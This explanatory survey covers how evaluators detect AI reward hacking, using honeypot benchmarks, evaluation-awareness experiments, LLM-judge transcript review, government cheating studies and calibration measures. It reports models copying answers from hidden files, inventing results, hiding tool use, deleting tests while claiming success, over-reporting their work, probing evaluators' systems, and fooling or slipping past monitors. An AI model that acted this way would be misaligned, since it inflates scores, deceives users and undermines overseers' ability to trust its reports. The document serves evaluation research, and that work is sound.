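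Gaming is an unlikely explanation for this drop. The researchers wrote new prompts that had not leaked, so the models could not have learned the answers. The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark. And a stricter scoring rule lowers scores automatically. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$ of the time.

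The researchers also favoured unstable cases by keeping a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The benchmark is therefore good at finding unreliable behaviour, but its percentages don't show how often models make mistakes on ordinary easy questions.

Even without such selection, the way a question is presented has a large effect on results. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models 2,365 school science questions in 32 ways, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Results from any one presentation were a poor guide to which questions were hard for a model, with a reliability of at most 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging over all 32 raised this to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. Even some accurate models were unstable across presentations, and the change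 with the largest effect differed from model to model. A drop in score on a single reworded test is therefore weak evidence that a model gamed the original.

Evaluators can separate gaming from fragility by giving the same altered questions to the system as it was before optimisation. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 85% on the original questions, but only from 66% to 72% on reworded ones. The gap was 4 points before training, because the model was already somewhat fragile, and 13 points afterwards, so 9 of the 15 points gained depend on the original wording. If each test has 500 questions and the four results vary independently, the standard error of that 9-point change is about 4 points, so a much smaller effect could easily be chance.

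A gap that grows in this way shows that training has improved the score more than the ability behind it. The model may have memorised answers, learned a quirk of the grader or overfitted to familiar phrasing. To find out which, evaluators have to examine how the model reaches its answers, or give it a task designed so that honest work would not produce the suspicious result.

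## Tasks with planted shortcuts

Evaluators can measure how readily a system games its metric by giving it a task with a shortcut they know about and counting how often it takes the shortcut. They look for signs that honest work would not leave, such as passing a test that a correct solution would fail or opening a file that holds the answers. Researchers often call such a task a honeypot.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

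ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changes their tests to conflict with the instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a list in ascending order while a test requires descending order. A model can then pass only by violating the instructions, such as by deleting the test or writing code that treats the test's inputs as a special case. The model's pass rate is therefore its gaming rate, and researchers can measure it without interpreting what the model did.

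This rule still counts a failed attempt at gaming as honest. A model might also reasonably treat a test as better evidence of what the user wants than a sentence in the description, since OpenAI's audits found that real benchmarks contain many tests with unstated requirements. The design works best when the instructions specify what to do if they conflict with the tests.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench as measuring whether a model will fabricate a solution when none exists. Thaman's own benchmark measures how often a model takes a shortcut when it could have done the work properly.

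### Shortcuts beside an honest route

Thaman tested 13 models on four families of tasks, each with six steps. The agents had to clean data and train a predictive model on it, trace a fault through server logs, speed up a slow program, or rebuild missing records from fragments in many files. Thaman left open weaknesses that are common in public benchmarks, such as grading scripts and answer files in folders that the agent can read, but did not add any. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead inserts shortcuts into an established set of command-line tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses them.

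In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log and list the entries that met certain conditions, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 looked through the task folder, found an index file that the instructions didn't mention, and copied the answers from it in two commands. The list was correct, and only the record of which files o3 had read revealed the shortcut. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file. A recalculation on hidden data showed that the figures were false.

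For eight of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut, on the standard tasks and on harder versions of them.

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
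| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Thaman classified the runs by applying fixed rules to their logs. Thaman then checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags, and checked 50 unflagged runs and found no gaming. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could involve gaming, which is more than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' standard rates. Thaman therefore calls the published rates lower bounds.

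The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but offered the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 commands, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The shortcut rate rose for all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be chance, although the small increases for the two Claude models that had a rate of zero on the standard versions could be due to chance. A rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't take shortcuts on hard ones.

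### Training, longer chains and hardening

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher than V3's in all four task families, ranging from 12.1% for data processing to 15.8% for speeding up programs.

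Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, but the two models differ in all of their later training, and Thaman treats the comparison as observational. The Claude 4.5 models also went through some reinforcement learning, yet took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. V3's results for single families, which range from 0.4% to 0.8%, can't be simple shares of the 60 steps that each model attempted per family, because one exploit would already be 1.7%. That discrepancy is much too small to explain the overall gap of 13 points.

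Thaman also linked steps into chains, with each step's output becoming the next step's input. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common at three or four, and much more common at five, and their frequency changed little at six and seven. According to Thaman, the increase at five occurs because the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can't confirm its own work.

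Longer chains also give an agent more opportunities to take a shortcut. If the chance were 1.7% at every step, an agent would take at least one shortcut in 3.4% of two-step chains and 8.2% of five-step chains, close to the 8.1% average Thaman reports for five-step chains. A constant rate per step could therefore explain much of the overall rise, but not a jump followed by a plateau. The shape of the curve is uncertain because each model ran only five chains of each length. That makes 65 chains per length across all models, so 8.1% is about five chains.

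Thaman hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, checking outputs more strictly, verifying each step, randomising intermediate results and limiting which files the agent could read. The rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models were the same before and after, so the low rate in the hardened environment is weak evidence of how inclined they are to take a shortcut when one is available.

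### Gray Swan's tracker

The models Thaman tested are now at least a year old. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker for newer models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, at the start of December 2026. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

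OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than gaming a metric. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

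Gray Swan's overview doesn't give the number of runs. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8% would be one of them. The exact 95% interval for one case in 125 is 0.02% to 4.4%. But 4.1% and 62.8% of 125 are not whole numbers, so some scenarios probably had several variants, making the total higher than 125. Faisal quotes an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Astra may therefore be no better than the two Claude models, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and any of these three models.

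These intervals describe what would happen if Gray Swan ran the same scenarios again. Repeating a scenario adds no new kinds of shortcut, so the effective sample size for a claim about other tasks is closer to 25. If Astra cheated in one scenario out of 25, the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat at least once in five attempts could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. That range is valid only if the scenarios are a random sample of the tasks people care about, but Gray Swan chose them for their shortcuts.

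### When a model recognises the test

A model may avoid a shortcut because it works honestly on every task, or because the task looks like a test. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tries to distinguish these explanations by adding one line to the start of a honeypot's prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

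The result comes from a couple of days' work on one honeypot. peralice calls the research very tentative and describes the honeypot as very obvious and unlike the models' usual tasks. The post was originally titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice later changed the title because they were no longer sure it was true, and referred readers to a comment by Tim Hua.

The experiment shows that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when someone tells it about the test, but it doesn't measure how often the model recognises a test unaided. Adding the line changed Fable 5.2's rate, which suggests that the model had not already been treating every run as a test. Fable 5.1's rate stayed steady, and that model may have missed the significance of the line or may have understood it and carried on.

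Fable 5.2's results on other tasks suggest that it sometimes recognises tests by itself. On a set of honeypots that peralice's group is developing, it took almost no shortcuts in most environments and averaged about 10% overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet on an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed grader, it moved work outside the part of the program that the grader timed and tuned its solution to the test data. It also misreported numbers in its own code, in runs that peralice at first took for grader errors. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. One ordinary task is little evidence for that, though the two models also performed similarly in Gray Swan's scenarios.

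Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of honeypots, and takes the shortcut at rate $g_1$ when it recognises one and $g_0$ when it doesn't. Evaluators then observe

$$a\,g_1 + (1-a)\,g_0.$$

If a model takes 7% of shortcuts when it recognises a honeypot ($g_1$) and 34% when it doesn't ($g_0$), and it recognises nine honeypots in ten, the observed rate is 9.7%. In ordinary work that never resembles a test, the same model would take 34% of the shortcuts it found. Training against familiar honeypots can widen this difference if it teaches the model to avoid shortcuts only where it recognises a honeypot.

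Estimates of $a$ are scarce. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a gaming rate.

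Recognising a test doesn't always prevent bad behaviour either. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind project, placed opportunities for sabotage in four production codebases and gave models goals that conflicted with their developers' wishes. Models that suspected a test usually passed up these opportunities, but some took them anyway. The project studied covert sabotage, so its results may not apply to inflated scores.

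### What the model thinks the task allows

An added line can also change how a model understands the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out from its own knowledge and reasoning. In five new attempts, Astra read the definition every time and never used the engine.

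Even with only five attempts, a change from 20 out of 20 to none is far too large to be luck. Hoang thinks that if a model was trained to use tools, they could fairly count as part of its ability. The hidden engine use is harder to excuse, because a user who saw only the wins would have overestimated how well Astra plays. Still, evaluators who want to interpret a high rate of shortcut use as gaming need to state plainly what the task forbids, which makes the task look more like a test.

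### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Evaluators can reduce this problem by using shortcuts that occur in normal work. In OverclaimBench, the shortcut is to skip part of the job. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text files, then compared each final report with the files the agent had opened. In two thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user, so roughly half of all runs ended in a misleading report. These runs missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

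An existing benchmark may already contain enough shortcuts without planting more. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of security exercises where the agent must find a hidden string of text. The models cheated in 37.1% of their passes, for example by looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Counting those passes as failures lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

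Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model had only one attempt per task and prompt, so a few extra cases among 23 could be due to chance.

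The most natural tasks are the ones users set. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported the conversion as complete.

This 2% is consistent with much higher rates on honeypots, because most real tasks may offer no useful shortcut. The base rate of gaming is the share of tasks with a workable shortcut multiplied by the chance that the model takes it. If one task in twenty has a shortcut and the model takes 34% of them, the base rate is 1.7%. Honeypots measure only the chance that the model takes a shortcut, while the rate in real sessions combines both factors. The base rate will probably rise if a team moves the model to work with weaker checks, because more of those tasks will have a workable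 shortcut.

Agents may also cheat more when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A honeypot that tests one agent at a time would miss this effect.

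## Reading the record of the work

Some gaming leaves no sign in the answer, as when o3 copied the list in Thaman's benchmark, so evaluators also read the full record of the run, called a transcript. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript contains the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (such as commands and web searches), and the tools' output. The security exercises that Kouremetis studied produced about 111 messages per run. Nobody can closely read thousands of transcripts that long, so evaluators usually have LLM judges read them all and then have people check the suspicious parts.

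### Rules, judges and checks

Evaluators first write down what the task permits, and this can expose faults in their own instructions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs CVE-Bench, a test in which an agent has to attack a server through a particular software flaw. The instructions didn't say that the agent had to use that flaw, and they banned looking up further information about it, although CAISI thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer instructions reduced false flags.

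The judge then needs enough context to apply the rules. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models act as judges. Each receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known forms of cheating, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. An "other" category covers cheating that isn't on the list. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, gives a reason and cites the relevant messages. CAISI counts an average confidence of 5 or above as a detection. Before the judges had the intended solutions, they often flagged honest work on security exercises, where the answer can be hidden in many legitimate places.

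Labels on whole runs show how often gaming occurs, while labels on single actions show reviewers where to look and whether an attempt had any effect. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent tried to tamper with stored files, gave up, and then passed by disabling a check in a different way, so the abandoned attempt did not affect the score.

Judges can miss single actions in long transcripts. Kouremetis found that the judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, including a search for the answer file around step 200. A second program therefore scanned every transcript for known patterns, the judge reviewed each new match in context, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The pipeline automatically accepted a run as clean if neither the judge nor the program flagged it, so a new kind of cheating that both missed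 would have gone unnoticed.

CAISI first had its judges flag too much, including every internet search, and narrowed the criteria as people reviewed the flags. Evaluators can discard false flags later, but they may never learn about a kind of cheating that the judges weren't looking for. CAISI also used disagreements between judges to find unclear rules and stored the human labels to test later versions.

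Checking only the runs a judge flagged can't show how much gaming it missed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that people also label a sample of unflagged runs, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts. *hacktrace* (2026) followed this approach with 305 coding transcripts. An annotator from outside the research team labelled runs from every category the judge had used, plus 30 runs classed as honest by fixed rules. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the validation whenever the judge model changes, because a new model may apply the same instructions differently.

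Because random samples often miss rare gaming, evaluators also test the judge on known cases. METR (2025) published a collection of such cases called MALT. It includes 103 runs in which models gamed a task without being prompted to, and 1,014 honest runs that people reviewed. Another 8,229 runs are only presumed honest, and METR expects about 6% of those labels, or about 490, to be wrong. That is nearly five times the number of unprompted gaming runs, so METR tested its monitors only on reviewed runs.

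When METR allowed false flags on 5% of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with gaming or deliberate underperformance. If 2% of all runs had such behavior, and a monitor caught 85% of them at that false-flag rate, only 26% of its flags would be correct, and people would have to discard the rest. The measured catch rates may also be too high, because METR found its natural examples through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and the collection can't include gaming that all of these missed.

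### The UK study

In July 2026, AISI published a study of five models on its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string in a simulated environment. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that aims to reach the goal by a shortcut and is outside the task's scope or against its rules. An LLM monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run, then labelled the run as a whole and the individual actions within it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports results from 475 runs per model. The 95% margins in the table account only for sampling error.

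| Model | Runs with detected cheating | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | ±3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | ±3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | ±2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | ±2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | ±2.4 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. If several runs used the same task, the true margins of error are wider. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

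The monitor counted attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. One attempt set off a security alert. AISI had misconfigured a task, making it unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems.

AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. To estimate how many, AISI ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, but the published study doesn't give the miss rate. As with MALT, this kind of estimate leaves out any cheating that people overlooked.

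False flags, by contrast, raise the figures. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them but did not publish how many remained. If the monitor caught 85% of cheating and never flagged an honest run, the true rate for Mythos Preview would be about 9.2%. If it also flagged 5% of honest runs, like METR's monitors, the true rate would be about 3.5%. AISI's rates are therefore lower bounds only if the cheating runs the monitor missed outnumber the honest runs it flagged.

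### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

AISI also tried two methods that take less work. One was to ask the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood the rules. In those cases, a sincere answer doesn't help evaluators detect the cheating, but it may help them find an unclear rule.

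The other method was to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this analysis. In other cases, a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning once included doubt about whether a planned step was allowed, and the model then took a different prohibited step.

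Kouremetis's results also suggest that explicit admissions are rare. Under the strictest warning, models cheated in about 43 runs, and in seven of them the reasoning mentioned the rule against cheating before the model broke it. A monitor that searched only for such admissions would have missed the other 36 or so.

A model's written reasoning can still show why it took an action. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered a required parameter from a project's release notes. But METR found that monitors detected gaming about equally well with and without access to the reasoning, and suspects this is because gaming usually leaves traces in the code or other output. Access mattered much more for detecting deliberate underperformance, since a model that fails on purpose may produce the same output as one that tries and fails.

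### CAISI's search of past logs

CAISI used its three-judge system to search logs that it had collected for other purposes. It counted only runs that succeeded because of cheating, and people confirmed every case. Hamin and Edelman report these rates, again as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | Form of gaming | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination: finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
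| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination: reading later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming: removing checks or writing code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Grader gaming: crashing the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

These averages hide large differences between models and between tasks. The 0.2% for grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified comes from five cases, all of which CAISI found involved OpenAI's o4-mini. That model attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was 1%. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks, so the 4.8% may reflect faults in those tasks more than any model's tendency to exploit them.

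Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one part of the analysis tried to guess the hidden answer on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Models also edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the files before grading. A search limited to successful cheating would miss behaviour that could inflate the score on a less protected test.

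Kouremetis's rate for Cybench, 37.1%, is far higher than CAISI's 0.3%, partly because it is a share of passes rather than of all runs. The 78 passes that involved cheating are 15.4% of the 506 runs without a warning, which is the fairer comparison. Kouremetis also counted any pass that contained signs of cheating, even if the cheating hadn't produced the answer, and tested newer models with built-in web search tools. The paper suggests that the standard instructions in other evaluations may have suppressed cheating. That is unlikely to explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI says its Cybench instructions had not forbidden looking up answers online.

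### Three methods compared in EvilGenie

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared LLM judges, held-out tests and a check for edited test files with human review. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent could read and edit the test files, but the researchers withheld 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. The LLM judges saw the problem and the final code, not the full transcript. People reviewed every solution that any method flagged as possible gaming.

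GPT-5, acting as judge, wrongly flagged three honest solutions among the 308 from Codex and Claude Code, a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 2 of 12 gaming cases, or 16.7%, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 11 cases, which would make the miss rate 18%. With so few cases, neither estimate is precise. For 2 out of 12, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 48%. The miss rate also leaves out any gaming that escaped every method, because the researchers assumed that almost all unflagged solutions were honest after checking only some of them.

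Both misses involved the same problem, whose tests included a wrong answer. The judge had not seen the tests, so code written to produce that wrong answer may have looked like an ordinary mistake. CAISI gives its judges this kind of context.

The held-out tests flagged a solution if it passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. They flagged 14 solutions across the three agents. Reviewers classed seven as gaming and three as heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. There were also 14 gaming cases in total, so the held-out tests caught half of them. Of the seven they missed, four passed every test and three failed at least one visible test.

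The file check flagged one edit that reviewers classed as gaming and five cases in which Gemini deleted the test script after passing the tests. Gabor and colleagues think the deletions came from training the model to tidy up its own files. All six solutions were correct. All the other gaming cases involved hard-coded answers, which a check for edited files can't detect.

Held-out tests added little to what the judges caught, partly because the withheld tests were a random portion of the original set. A program that handles only the common kind of input can pass both portions, and three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions did. Gallego's held-out settings revealed more because they changed conditions that the programs depended on, and because Gallego measured speed as well as correctness. The judges in *EvilGenie* also had a fairly easy task, since a table of hard-coded answers stands out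 in a short contest program. Gabor and colleagues note that ImpossibleBench's judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where an agent changes a large existing project.

### When the label is disputed

How evaluators define gaming can matter more than the judge's error rate. In *EvilGenie*, Claude Code hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the 145 problems with sound tests and submitted heuristic solutions on another 20.7%. Its gaming rate is 2.1% or 22.8%, depending on whether heuristics count. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics separately from hard-coding because a heuristic may be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve. Only six of the 30 heuristic solutions passed all the visible tests.

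The tests for the nine remaining problems rejected some correct answers or contained errors. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. An agent that corrects a faulty test may be helping its user, even if the rules forbid editing the file. Evaluators could record separately whether the score is valid and whether the agent broke a stated rule, because one may not imply the other.

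The same action can also be allowed in one situation and forbidden in another. In Kouremetis's exercises, an agent could research an attack technique online, but could not look up a solution to that exercise. Reading the answer file was cheating if the agent found it on its own machine, but was the goal of the exercise if the agent first broke into the target server. A pattern search can't reliably distinguish these cases, so a judge or a person has to follow what the agent was doing.

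Wording can also affect the behaviour, as in Hoang's chess experiment. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says that the exact task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Its headline estimate also depended heavily on how it treated the flagged runs. *Incident-Arena* (2026) traces one attack on a grader to its own instructions, which omitted the criteria for submitting work. A model comparison is therefore hard to interpret unless every model received the same instructions and the judges applied the same rules.

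### Judges with the same blind spots

A judge may also accept an agent's excuses. Saxena, who worked on Hodoscope, a tool to help people supervise AI agents, writes that LLM monitors were surprisingly easy to persuade and often accepted an agent's sophisticated reasons for gaming a task. This may be because developers train agents and monitors in similar ways. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 judged code that GPT-5 had written, although the researchers also used judges from other model families.

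Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. *BAITBENCH* also compared their verdicts with human labels on a small set of mostly difficult cases. In the 25 cases with clear verdicts, each judge disagreed with the human label six times, and five of those disagreements were on the same cases. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only one or two.

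This doesn't prove that similar training caused the errors, because some cases are hard for any reader and the human labels may be wrong. We also can't infer much from the sample about the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs. Even so, people need to check some of the runs on which the judges agree.

Judges may be more useful for ranking runs than for giving final verdicts. In *Incident-Arena*, one judge labelled many more runs as suspicious than the others did, but the judges agreed more on how runs ranked by suspicion than on which category each belonged to. A team could have people review the most suspicious runs first, even if it doesn't trust the judge's threshold.

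Comparing runs can also make gaming easier to see. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 coding transcripts, 249 of which contained no gaming. On a measure that combines precision and recall, GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it judged them in groups. Judges had more trouble detecting gaming when they had to understand the code's purpose than when the gaming was visible in the code's form. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and was told to make the gaming hard to spot, so these scores may not match performance on natural cases.

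Zheng and colleagues point out that a transcript may not record which files the system made available, which of the agent's changes reached the grader, or where the final score came from, so even a careful reader may not find this evidence there. Their BenchShield software collects it from the testing system itself instead of relying on the agent's account. In their tests, BenchShield determined with 96% accuracy whether an agent had used an available shortcut, compared with 36% for a detector that had only the transcript.

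Such records still need interpretation. In one of their examples, an agent downloaded the hidden labels for a data-matching task and converted them into the required format. It submitted an ordinary file through the approved route and passed all ten checks. To recognise the gaming, a reviewer had to understand what the downloaded file was.

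## Measuring inflated confidence

Evaluators can detect inflated confidence only by looking at many answers and comparing the system's stated confidence with the share that were right. A single wrong answer given with 95% confidence is not enough evidence, because one in twenty such answers should be wrong even when the stated confidence is accurate. Copying is different in this respect, since the transcript of a single run can show that an agent copied its answer.

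### Where a confidence figure comes from

Evaluators who have access to a model's token probabilities can calculate its confidence without asking for it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities that the model gave to each token $y_i$ of its answer to a question $q$:

$$\text{Conf}(y) = \prod_{i} \pi(y_i \mid q, y_{<i}).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. A model that has high confidence in a fact but could phrase it in ten ways will get a low figure, and so will any long answer. Twenty tokens at 99% each give 82%, and 500 give less than 1%, so the method works best for short answers.

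Companies often withhold these probabilities for their commercial models, so most evaluators ask the model for a number instead. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the number is also text that the model has learned to write, and it may depend on the prompt's wording.

A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are the same, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This takes several times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence of 100% in that wrong answer.

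Whatever the source, evaluators then pair each confidence figure with an outcome, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The grader has to be trustworthy, because one that overrates answers will also make the confidence look justified.

### A calibration table

Suppose a system has given 1,000 answers, and reviewers have checked them all.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
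|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 504 | 84% | 11 |
| 80% | 300 | 228 | 76% | 4 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 |
| Average: 87% | 1,000 | 792 | 79.2% | 7.8 |

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ for its outcome, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i),$$

which here is 87 − 79.2 = 7.8 points. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so sampling error alone can't explain the gap.

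Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy inside each band, ignores the direction of the difference, and averages the results by the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\big|.$$

In the table, ECE is 0.6 × 11 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8 points, the same as the signed gap, because no band is underconfident. The two differ when some bands are overconfident and others are underconfident. If 294 of the 300 answers at 80% had been right, that band would be underconfident by 18 points, the signed gap would fall to 1.2 points, and ECE would rise to 12. A team that tracked only the signed gap would think the system had become almost perfectly calibrated, although the 95% band was as overconfident as before.

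ECE depends on how evaluators draw the bands. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bands of equal width and warn that the result is sensitive to this choice. With a single band for all answers, ECE equals the size of the signed gap. Very narrow bands inflate ECE, because chance variation in each band's accuracy is counted as error. If a perfectly calibrated system gave all its answers at around 80% confidence, and evaluators split them into bands of ten answers each, its ECE would be nearly 10 points.

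Researchers use AUROC to measure whether a system is more confident when it is right, which neither of the previous measures shows. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and the system in the table scores 0.60. AUROC is worth reporting alongside ECE because a system can pass a calibration check even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

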